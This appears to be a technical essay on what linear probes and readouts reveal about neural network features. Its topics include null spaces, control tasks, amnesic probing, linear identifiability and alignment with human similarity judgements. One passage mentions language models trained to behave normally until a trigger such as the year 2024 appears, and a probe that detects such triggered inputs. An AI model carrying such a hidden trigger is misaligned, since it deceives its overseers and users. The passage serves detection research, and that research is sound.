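The logits stay the same exactly when Wv = 0. The vectors v that satisfy this equation form the *null space* of the readout. Each word contributes one equation, which requires the dot product of that word's weights and v to be zero. Each equation removes at most one dimension from the space of possible v. With 15 words and 4,096 numbers in v, the null space has at least 4,096 − 15 = 4,081 dimensions. For AlexNet's own output layer, which has 1,000 categories, it has at least 3,096.

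There may be more null directions, because some of the equations can be redundant. In the running example, the flower row (−1, 1, 0) is the car row minus the bird row, so the three words impose only two separate conditions on three numbers, which leaves one null direction. The number of separate conditions is called the *rank* of W. A null direction usually changes several numbers in the vector at once. For example, if each word gave the first two numbers equal weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would leave all the logits unchanged.

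Softmax can discard one more direction, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. With 15 words, only 14 differences between logits matter, so at least 4,082 directions leave the probabilities unchanged. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reports that making a picture brighter or darker shifted the logits of a classifier trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. Softmax removes this brightness information to the extent that the shift is the same for every category.

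The 4,081 directions that the 15-word readout ignores don't necessarily hold 99.6% of the information in layer 7. The vectors of real pictures may hardly vary along many of them. Layer 7 also has no negative outputs, so a vector can move only so far along some of these directions before it becomes one that the layer could never produce.

The null space depends on the readout, so another readout of the same vectors can have a different one. Adding the word "outdoor" with weights (0, 0, 1) to the running example would make the third number affect the output. This supports Wen and colleagues' plan to apply various classifiers to the same decoded vectors, because each can recover something that the others ignore.

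If there are more categories than features, the null space may contain only the zero vector. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) discusses this case for ViT-B/16, which has 768 features and 1,000 ImageNet categories. If its readout has the full rank of 768, every change in the feature vector changes some logit, and one could recover the vector from the logits.

But people often keep only the probability of the predicted category. Shin and Kim point out that this single number is insensitive to small changes in 767 of the 768 directions. Some of the variation lost this way helps to spot mistakes. They removed the 512 directions of greatest variation from each vector and measured how far the remainder lay from training examples of the predicted category. In 382 of 385 comparisons, combining this distance with the probability ranked correct predictions above wrong ones at least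 as well as the probability alone did. The gain can be very small, such as 0.08 percentage points for one version of ViT-B/16.

### Looking for meaning in the null space

The algebra gives the size of the null space but not its content. The null space might contain only details that a classifier should ignore, such as the background, or it might contain information about the category. In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for determining what it contains. SING stands for Semantic Interpretation of the Null-space Geometry.

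They split each feature vector into a part that affects the logits and a part in the null space, then removed the null-space part. In the running example, this turns (2, 1, 3) into (2, 1, 0). Both vectors give the same logits, so any difference in meaning between them has no effect on the readout's output. To describe that difference, they fitted a linear translator from each network's feature space to the image vectors of CLIP, which can compare pictures with phrases.

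Two angles summarise the result:

- The *image score* is the angle between the translated vectors before and after removal. It measures how much the content changes overall.
- The *attribute score* is the angle to a phrase before removal minus the angle to it afterwards. The usual phrase is "an image of a" followed by the correct category. If the angle to "an image of a porcupine" grows from 70 to 75 degrees, the attribute score is −5, and its size indicates how much porcupine-related content was in the null part.

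Yadid and colleagues think a good classifier should combine large image scores with small attribute scores, because it can safely ignore the background but not the features that identify the category. The supplement to *Make it SING* describes attribute scores below about 3 degrees and image scores below about 10 as barely perceptible in generated pictures.

Yadid and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 vectors from each of five ImageNet networks, covering all 1,000 categories. DinoViT had the highest ratio of image score to attribute score, and its attribute scores were typically below 1 degree. ResNeXt101 had the lowest ratio, with large and highly variable attribute scores, so its null space held the most category-related content relative to the overall change. In ResNet50, categories such as "porcupine" and "sports car" had much more of their content in the null space than others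 did.

They also took the vectors of sports car pictures and moved each one towards the phrase "an image of a jellyfish", only along null directions, until the image score reached 40 degrees. The logits still corresponded to a sports car. The table gives the resulting attribute scores and the number of null directions each network has if its readout has full rank.

| Network | Features | Null directions | Shift towards "jellyfish" |
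|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 1,792 | 792 | 12.4° |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 1,048 | 12.0° |
| ResNeXt101 | 2,048 | 1,048 | 11.2° |
| BiTResNetv2 | 2,048 | 1,048 | 9.2° |
| DinoViT | 1,024 | 24 | 5.0° |

The third column suggests a different explanation for DinoViT's good results. Yadid and colleagues define the null space by the rank of W, so its dimension is the number of features minus the rank. Their code for DinoViT assumes 1,024 features, which leaves 24 null directions for 1,000 categories. A random direction has on average 51% of its squared length in ResNet50's null space, but 2.3% in DinoViT's. DinoViT's null space may contain little category-related content because it is so small. The ratio of the two scores partly corrects for this, since a small null space should reduce the image score too. In the jellyfish experiment, however, the overall change was the same for every network,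 and DinoViT had far fewer directions available.

When a network has fewer features than categories and W has full rank, the null space contains only the zero vector, so there is nothing to remove. Both SING scores would then be zero, regardless of how well the network separates category from background. If W has a lower rank, some null directions remain. In real networks, some directions may also affect the logits only slightly, so the size of the null space can depend on how small an effect counts as zero. Yadid and colleagues confirmed that removing the null part left the logits nearly unchanged, whereas changes of equal length in other directions had a noticeable effect.

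### Does the meaning come from CLIP?

The main objection to SING is that its descriptions come from CLIP, since the classifier's null space contains only numbers. The translator is also imperfect. On 2,000 test pictures, the average cosine similarity between the translated vectors and CLIP's own was 0.89, or an angle of about 27 degrees, which is much larger than most of the attribute scores. Some of the error should cancel out because the same translator handles the vector before and after removal, but it may not all cancel.

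Yadid and colleagues repeated the comparison with EVA02 in place of CLIP, and the five networks ranked in the same order, so the ranking is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of CLIP. But EVA02 also relates pictures to text, so it could share some of CLIP's biases, and repeating the comparison does not correct for the unequal sizes of the null spaces.

SING's other check tested the translator. It removed the null part from the vectors, trained classifiers on them before and after translation, and compared the accuracies across networks. The correlation was 0.972, so networks with more accurate classifiers before translation also tended to have more accurate ones afterwards. However, the check used only the part of each vector that affects the logits, so it doesn't show that the translator also handles the null part correctly, and SING's conclusions depend on that part.

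Even with a perfect translator, a large attribute score would show only that the null space contains category-related information, not that the readout has lost it. For example, one number in the visible part of the vector and another in the null part may both indicate spines on a porcupine. If the translator uses both, removing the null part changes the translation, even though the readout still has the information it needs.

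A more direct test, which needs no image-text model, is to remove the visible part instead and train a new classifier on the null part alone. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) reports a test of this kind. The networks had learned from unlabelled pictures using a projection head, an extra final layer that transforms the feature vector during training. The researchers took the part of each vector that a linear projection head ignores and used it for classification. The complete vector gave the best results, but the ignored part did better than the head's output on every collection except ImageNet. So the null space in these networks contained a good deal of information about categories. A projection head has a different purpose from an output layer, so we can't take a figure for AlexNet from this result. But one could run the same test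 on layer 7 by training a classifier for new words on the part of each vector that the 15-word readout ignores.

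## What an accurate readout shows about the network

The 15-category readout that Wen and colleagues trained on layer 7 of AlexNet has an error rate of 13.16%, so a classifier can clearly use the vectors to tell the categories apart. But AlexNet itself represents birds, ships and indoor scenes only if the readout found these categories in the vectors rather than constructing them, and if the network uses what the readout found. Either condition can be false even when the readout is highly accurate.

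### How many labellings a linear readout can fit

With thousands of weights, a linear readout can fit a great many labellings, including meaningless ones. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out exactly how many. There are 2^N ways to sort N points into two groups. Suppose the points are in n dimensions and in general position, which in a plane means that no three of them lie on a line. The number of sortings that a flat boundary can separate is then

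2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose n)]

where (N−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of N−1. For three points in a plane this gives 8, which is all of them. For four points it gives 14 out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the sortings that put opposite corners together. For six points it gives 32 out of 64, exactly half.

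In n dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to n + 1 points for every way of dividing them into two groups, and 2(n + 1) points for half of the ways. For layer 7, with 4,096 features and a bias, these numbers are 4,097 and 8,194 pictures.

A perfect score on the training pictures can be worthless as evidence about the network. When Donahue and colleagues trained on 30 pictures per category of Caltech-101, they had about 3,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. If these were in general position, a linear readout could have fitted any labels, including random ones. Wen and colleagues had about 20,500 training pictures. If that many points are split at random into two equal groups, a flat boundary can almost never separate them. But a readout can still overfit without matching every label. Alain and Bengio suggest, as one remedy, fitting the readout to a fixed random subset of the features.

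A readout that has only memorised its training labels should do no better than chance on new pictures. Wen and colleagues' readout did far better than chance on its test pictures, so it can't merely have fitted noise.

Accuracy on new pictures doesn't show why the readout succeeds. If nearly all photographs of ships include the sea, a readout that detects water will do well on both the training and test pictures. The pattern the readout uses might also be easy to find in the pixels, in which case the network contributed little.

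Cover's result also applies to whole categories. Suppose the vectors of each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories lie close to a single point. Since 1,000 is far below 4,097, a flat boundary could separate any group of these categories from the rest. It would also work for new pictures, because their vectors would lie near their category's point. A readout could therefore learn a meaningless label that covers king penguins, trailer trucks and mushrooms, and apply it accurately to new pictures. AlexNet's real clusters are looser, so the accuracy would be lower, but it might still be well above chance.

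This affects the first step in Wen and colleagues' argument, from fine categories to coarse ones. With few dimensions, the step can fail even for "bird". Suppose sparrows are at 0, cars at 5 and penguins at 10 on a single dimension. A linear readout with three words can separate all three, but no threshold puts both birds on one side and the cars on the other. With 4,096 dimensions, a boundary for "bird" is much more likely to exist, but so is one for the nonsense word. A successful readout for "bird" therefore doesn't show that the network groups birds together.

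### Comparing the readout with controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used nonsense labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on vectors from ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, to predict the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag to use wherever it occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The test sentences contain many of the same words as the training sentences, so a probe can do well by recognising individual words and memorising their tags.

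A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra flexibility mainly helped the probe memorise the random tags. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6% but barely changed the real score, at 97.2%.

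Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. The table shows results for linear probes on ELMo's two context layers and on a version whose context layer had random weights but received word vectors from the trained model.

| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

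The second layer is hardly better than random weights when judged by accuracy alone. But a probe on the second layer is less able to memorise words, so its accuracy on real tags probably depends more on what the layer has learned about context.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks with random tags can be unlike natural language and rather trivial, since a lookup table of words seen in training solves them without learned weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the vectors come from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, and low selectivity doesn't always mean the probe is too powerful.

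The equivalent control for layer 7 would be to assign one of the 15 words at random to each ImageNet category and train the same readout. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks three years after the study by Wen and colleagues, so there is no control result to compare with the 13.16%.

An untrained network provides another baseline. Alain and Bengio placed probes throughout a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. Even with random weights, the layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%, so a probe accuracy of 98% on this task is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

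Liang, Cheng and Wajid (August 2026) combined several controls in a study of geometry, *Decodable but Not Actionable*. They gave eight language models engineering sketches in text form, as lists of shapes and their measurements. One linear probe classified the relation between two shapes, such as "parallel", "tangent" or no constraint. Another classified the whole sketch as having too few constraints, too many or the right number. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, counts both missed cases and false alarms, and gives every category equal weight.

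| Classifier and input | Relation between two shapes | Status of the whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear classifier, raw measurements | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Boosted decision trees, raw measurements | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe, untrained models | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Linear probe, trained models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

Training adds between 0.174 and 0.220 to the probes' scores for relations, but only about 0.05 for the status of the whole sketch, where probes on untrained models do almost as well. Without the controls, the models would appear to represent status slightly better than relations. Boosted trees reach a similar score for relations from the raw measurements, so the trained models may not contain anything about relations that was missing from the text. Training seems to have put the information in a form that a linear classifier can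 use.

Liang and colleagues also trained relation probes on shuffled labels, and these probes scored about 0.12, roughly chance. This is the weakest of their controls because it rules out memorising but not the other explanations.

### Information that the network doesn't use

Even if a readout passes all these tests, the network may not use the information the readout decodes. Unlike layer 8, a new readout is something the experimenter adds to the network, and it can even rely on directions in layer 8's null space, which have no effect on layer 8's output.

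Liang and colleagues compared the probes' predictions with the models' own answers. They asked each model to complete a line stating the relation between two shapes, and took the label it scored highest. They tested each model and its probe on the same 2,000 pairs of shapes. The probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, and the models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time.

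Part of this gap comes from the models' bias toward certain labels whatever the input. Correcting for that raised their scores to 0.142–0.380, still far below the probes. Fine-tuning three of the models with LoRA on 400 labelled pairs raised their scores from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. But fine-tuning also changes the vectors, so we can't tell whether the models learned to output information that their vectors already contained. The experiment also used only one form of question, so it shows only that the models failed to output the relations in response to that form. They might still use the relations for something else.

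In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues looked for the parts of a language model that produce a probe's score. They trained probes on Gemma-2-2B for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, with accuracies between 80.1% and 90.0%. They then replaced part of each layer with a *transcoder*, a model that represents the layer's computation using many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which to the model's next token (a word or part of a word).

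This gave three groups of features: those used only by the probe, those used only to predict the next token, and those used for both. Palit and colleagues removed each group in turn. The table shows the probe's score after each removal, followed by the percentage of prompts where the model's top choice of next token changed.

| Concept | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
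|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Removing the probe-only features reduced the toxicity score by 60% and reversed the sign of the sentiment score, but never changed the next token. The reasoning and truthfulness scores moved only about a quarter of the way towards zero. The probes' accuracies did not reflect this difference, since those for toxicity, reasoning and truthfulness were within three percentage points of one another.

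Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" depend on separate circuits, which I think is too strong a reading of the table.

 

For three of the four concepts, the shared features mattered to the score at least as much as the probe-only ones, and removing them often changed the next token. Some of the difference between the groups comes from how the researchers formed them. They put a feature in the probe-only group because their tracing had found no important effect on the next token, so it isn't surprising that removing it didn't change the token. The share of the toxicity and sentiment scores that came from probe-only features is more informative. These features may still affect later words, which the experiment did not measure.

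The traces also show what some of the probes respond to. One feature appeared in the traces of 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the traces of recall-only prompts. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so the "reasoning" probe partly detects this type of question. Testing the probe on new questions from the same collections would not reveal this.

A probe may also read out information that the model has already finished using. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had a model work through logical expressions one step at a time. They compared probe accuracy with manifold capacity, a measure that is higher when two groups of vectors remain separable after projection onto fewer random dimensions. Capacity for a step's result peaked just before the model wrote the result down, then fell almost to its baseline,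 while probe accuracy stayed above 90% during the next two steps. Capacity rose again when a later step required the result. Chun and colleagues interpret this as a difference between retaining information and having it ready for use. The timing fits that interpretation but doesn't prove that the model relies on the separation.

### Removing the information

A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech, then projected every vector onto the classifier's null space, which removes the directions the classifier relied on. A new classifier may still be able to predict the property from other directions, so they repeated the two steps until no linear classifier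 did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

Removing directions can hurt a network's performance whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any directions were removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. This accuracy was high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
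|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Part of speech clearly matters to BERT's predictions. A probe can easily read out where a phrase starts, but removing that information did not harm the predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property. The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret, because removing it took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which destroys nearly all the information in the vector.

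The answer can also depend on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing the directions that encode the start of a phrase lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of the one in the first experiment.

When removing a property changes the network's behaviour, the cause may be some other property that shares the removed directions. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the correct labels back, which restored performance for most properties but not for grammatical role. The network may also use a property even if removing it leaves behaviour unchanged. Redundant copies or alternative pathways can preserve the behaviour, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal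 workings of neural networks. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers may recover the property from what remains. After Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still recover much of it.

These problems are smaller for AlexNet's layer 7, because the only layer after it, layer 8, is linear. No later non-linear layer can reconstruct "indoor" from what remains, and no pathway bypasses layer 7. One can therefore calculate from layer 8's weights whether the removed part affected the answer. Even if it did, that wouldn't prove that AlexNet uses the concept "indoor", because the same directions might help it to recognise sofas.

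Researchers can also add information to a vector instead of removing it. *Steering* shifts a vector along a chosen direction, and *activation patching* replaces part of one input's vector with the corresponding part of another's. Liang and colleagues tried to steer three models from "no constraint" to "parallel". At the greatest steering strength, this produced the intended answer at most 7.0% of the time, while random directions produced it up to 8.2%. This failure shows only that the chosen direction doesn't control the answer, since the model could still use the relation in a more complicated form.

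Steering that changes the intended concept may also change others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and used sparse autoencoders to find features for each. Most features responded to only one of these concepts, but steering the best feature for one concept often changed others. A steering test for "indoor" would therefore need to check that unrelated scores stay the same.

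### What linear probes can measure

Much of this criticism concerns conclusions that linear probes were never meant to support. Alain and Bengio proposed them to measure how suitable each layer's vectors are for a linear classifier, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. This suitability matters because a network's last layer is a linear classifier. The earlier layers cannot add information about the picture, but they can put that information into a form that the last layer can separate. In ResNet-50, a much deeper image network than AlexNet, probes for ImageNet's own categories had an error rate of 99% at the input and 31% after the last block of layers.

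Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. The comparison fits probes for new labels better than probes for ImageNet's own labels. A probe for ImageNet's labels has the same form and task as the layer it replaces, but a probe for "indoor" has a task the network wasn't trained for.

A layer can separate two categories with a single weighted sum only if a linear probe can read those categories from the layer before it. If layer 8 computes a weighted sum that separates indoor from outdoor pictures, that sum is itself a linear readout of layer 7, and a probe trained on layer 7 with enough pictures should do at least as well. So if even the best linear probe on layer 7 does no better than chance, no single weighted sum in layer 8 can separate the two groups.

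The same reasoning doesn't apply to layer 3, because the later layers can combine its numbers in non-linear ways. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against treating low probe accuracy as proof that a property is absent. They recommend using probes to find candidates, which researchers can then test by intervening in the network.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the network uses the information a readout detects. Barez and colleagues describe language models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024. A linear probe distinguished triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly, with a score above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A probe used as an alarm only has to be reliable. Similarly, the readout that Wen and colleagues used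 to label vectors with words can usefully label a vector "bird" even if layer 8 relies on a different pattern to recognise birds.

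## Whether distances between feature vectors follow meaning

A feature decoder's estimates are never exact, so it matters whether nearby vectors have related meanings. We can't judge this from the accuracy of the labels, because the distances between vectors can change while every label stays the same.

### The same labels with different distances

Let A be any invertible matrix. Replace every feature vector f with Af, and the readout's weights W with WA⁻¹. The logits become

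(WA⁻¹)(Af) + b = Wf + b

Applying an invertible matrix A to every feature vector and adjusting the classifier's weights to compensate leaves every logit, probability and label the same, but generally changes the distances between vectors. For example, A = diag(1, 10) multiplies the second number in each vector by 10, and dividing the classifier's weights on that number by 10 compensates. The point (0, 1) starts out nearer to the origin than (3, 0), but it moves to (0, 10) while (3, 0) stays where it is, so (3, 0) is now nearer.

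Rescaling one number in the feature vectors can also make distances follow meaning more closely. In the example of birds and cars against backgrounds of varying brightness, a bird against a dark sky was 2 units from a car at night and 100 units from a bird in full sun. Dividing the brightness by 100 reduces the distance between those two birds to 1, and any two birds are now closer together than any bird and car. A readout that uses only the first number labels every picture correctly in both spaces, although distances follow meaning only in the rescaled one.

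AlexNet itself allows this kind of change. If one multiplies all the incoming weights and the constant of a layer 7 unit by 10, its output also grows by exactly 10, because the only other step is replacing negative results with zero. Dividing layer 8's weights on that unit by 10 then restores the original logits. The two networks give the same answer for every possible picture but have different distances in layer 7. (This works for stretching or shrinking individual units. A rotation would usually require negative outputs, which layer 7 can't produce.)

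Regularisation weakens the argument in practice. Dividing a weight by 10 divides its squared penalty by 100, so stretching a number reduces the penalty for using it in the readout. Training a penalised readout on Af will therefore not give exactly WA⁻¹. Krizhevsky and colleagues also penalised large weights throughout AlexNet. If a unit's squared incoming weights and squared outgoing weights each add up to 1, stretching its output tenfold raises their total from 2 to 100.01, so the penalty would work against the change. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related argument by Kornblith and colleagues that comparisons between feature spaces should ignore rotations but not stretching. One of their reasons is that the relative scales of the features matter for the task.

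So a real network's distances aren't arbitrary. But the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, and small weights don't guarantee that similar pictures have feature vectors that are close together. If a readout with small weights confidently separates birds from cars, this shows at most that there is a wide gap between their feature vectors in some direction. That gap puts little constraint on the thousands of other directions, which also count towards the distance.

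### What two networks with the same outputs have in common

The invertible map changes the feature vectors without changing the output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under certain conditions, it is the only kind of change that does so. Suppose two networks each produce M features and use a softmax readout, and both give every label the same probability for every input. If a *diversity condition* holds, there is one invertible matrix A such that

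f′ = Af

for every input, where f and f′ are the two networks' feature vectors. Roeder and colleagues call this property *linear identifiability*.

The proof is short:

1. Take two labels, such as "bird" and "car", and divide one softmax probability by the other. The sums in the denominators cancel. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two rows of weights, multiplied by f. (The bias can be treated as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1.)
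2. The two networks give the same probabilities, so this quantity is the same in both.
3. Repeat this for M pairs of labels and stack the differences between rows into a matrix, L for the first network and L′ for the second. Then Lf = L′f′.
4. If both matrices are invertible, f′ = L′⁻¹Lf, so A = L′⁻¹L.

The diversity condition (the requirement in step 4) is that there are M pairs of labels whose weight differences are linearly independent in both networks. K categories give at most K − 1 independent differences, so K must be at least M + 1.

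Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks approach this ideal. They measured similarity with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear transformations that make two sets of vectors correlate as strongly as possible. The mean correlation is 1 if one set is an invertible linear transformation of the other. In a simulation with 18 categories and two features, the mean correlation rose close to 1 during training. In networks trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, it increased with the amount of training data and the size of the network. Four versions of the language model GPT-2 were more alike in their last layer, where the theorem applies, than in three earlier layers.

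But even exact agreement would not determine the distances. A could still be diag(1, 10), and then which of two pictures is closer to a third could depend on which network is used.

### When the outputs are only nearly the same

Two separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that even when two networks nearly agree, their feature vectors can be far from linear transformations of each other. They measured agreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' output probabilities, averaged over the inputs.

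A version of their construction with four words and two features is easy to check by hand. In the first network, the rows of weights for "cat", "dog", "truck" and "car" are at equal angles around a circle, in that order. Every picture has a feature vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as its word's row. The second network uses the order "cat", "car", "dog", "truck", and each picture moves with its word. Cats are 1.41 units from dogs and 2 units from trucks in the first network, but 2 units from dogs and 1.41 from trucks in the second. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, and cats and trucks are opposite each other only in the first network.

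Both networks label every picture correctly. If the rows of weights have length 3, the correct word has a probability of 0.907 and the KL divergence between the networks is 0.129. If the length is 10, the probability is 0.9999 and the divergence is only 0.0005, even though the feature vectors are the same. The least likely wrong word still differs between the networks, but all the wrong words now have such small probabilities that this difference adds very little to the divergence.

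When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18 in their simulation, the divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. So two networks can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still arrange their categories in unrelated ways.

Something similar happened when they repeatedly trained a network on CIFAR-10 with only two features. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. Their outputs were not nearly identical, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. With two features, each category has few possible neighbours, so the problem may be less severe with 4,096 features. The arrangement wasn't random, since trucks and automobiles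 were next to each other in every run.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a measure of agreement that does restore the link. The *logit distance* is the root mean square, over the inputs, of the straight-line distance between the two networks' lists of logits, after shifting each list so that it adds up to zero. In the four-word example it is 4.2 when the weights have length 3 and 14.1 when they have length 10, so it grows while the KL divergence shrinks. If d is the logit distance and m is the number of features, they proved that

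mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

Here μ is the variance of the logits along the m-th strongest direction of variation. If the logits vary enough in all m directions, a small logit distance guarantees that the features are nearly linear transformations of each other.

The KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if neither network assigns a probability below some minimum τ. Then d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. For τ = 0.0001, this factor is about 3.4 million, so the guarantee is useless unless the divergence is extremely small.

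The choice of measure matters when one network is trained to imitate another. Nielsen and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on artificial pictures of 33 kinds of bird, each with one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. They then trained student networks to match the teacher's outputs and fitted linear readouts to predict the attributes from the students' features.

| Network | Accuracy on kinds of bird | Accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
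|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student matching probabilities (KL divergence) | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student matching logits (absolute differences) | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student matching logits (squared differences) | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would give about 3% accuracy on the attributes. The first student named the birds slightly more accurately than its teacher but lost nearly all the attribute information that a linear readout could recover. Equal accuracy on one set of labels therefore doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on another, let alone similar distances between feature vectors.

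These theorems apply only in part to the 15-word readout that Wen and colleagues trained on AlexNet's layer 7. The readout has the right mathematical form, and its probabilities for any finite set of pictures have a minimum above zero, though that minimum may be tiny. But 15 words are far too few for the diversity condition, which requires at least 4,097 words for 4,096 features. AlexNet's own 1,000 categories are also too few.

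With 15 words, step 3 of the proof gives only 14 independent equations. Two networks with the same 15 probabilities must agree on those 14 combinations of features, but the rest of their vectors need not be related linearly, or at all. In the earlier three-word example, where every word gave the third number a weight of 0, a second network could replace that number with its square without changing the probabilities. The condition could hold if the readout used 14 features or fewer, but even then the theorem would not determine the distances.

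### Comparing distances with human judgements

Labels can't determine whether distances between feature vectors follow meaning, so one has to measure the distances. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared these distances with people's choices in an odd-one-out task in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. People saw pictures of three objects and chose the one least like the other two. The data came from an earlier study with 1.46 million responses covering 1,854 kinds of object.

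To pick the odd one out of three pictures using a network, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between each pair of feature vectors, which depends on the angle between them. The picture left out of the most similar pair was the odd one out. Random guessing would agree with people a third of the time. People disagree with one another, so no method could agree with them more than about 67.2% of the time.

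Muttenthaler and colleagues then learned a linear transformation of each network's vectors that made the network's choices fit the human ones better, and tested it on held-out objects. This transformation corresponds to A in the invertible-map argument, except that human judgements determine it. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people | Agreement after transformation |
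|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, cosine softmax | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-50, logit penalty | 77.7% | 47.7% | 54.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |

AlexNet's score is about halfway between chance and the maximum, so its distances partly follow meaning. For networks trained on ImageNet labels, the score before transformation is the better of the penultimate layer's and the logits' scores, while the score after transformation always comes from the penultimate layer. AlexNet's penultimate layer, layer 7, could therefore have scored below 50.5% before the transformation and improved by more than the table shows.

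The two ResNet-50 networks differ in their training objective. Their ImageNet accuracy is almost the same, but their agreement with people differs by more than five percentage points. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.099. The odd-one-out format doesn't explain this low correlation. The researchers built a similar task from the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, with two pictures from one category and one from another, and the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on that task was 0.70. Human judgements of similarity evidently depend on more than these broad categories.

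CLIP's results show how misleading the original distances can be. Before the transformation, distances between its vectors match human similarity judgments less often than AlexNet's do, and afterwards they match much more often. CLIP's vectors contained a good deal of information about human similarity, but the original scaling of the directions kept it from showing in the distances. AlexNet improves far less, so scaling alone doesn't explain its lower score. The researchers found no linear transformation of layer 7 that brings it near the human maximum. They didn't test non-linear transformations, which might do better.

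### What the distances depend on

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) studied why VGG-16 differs from people, which an overall score doesn't show. VGG-16 is a good stand-in for AlexNet because its penultimate layer also outputs 4,096 non-negative numbers and it was trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet categories.

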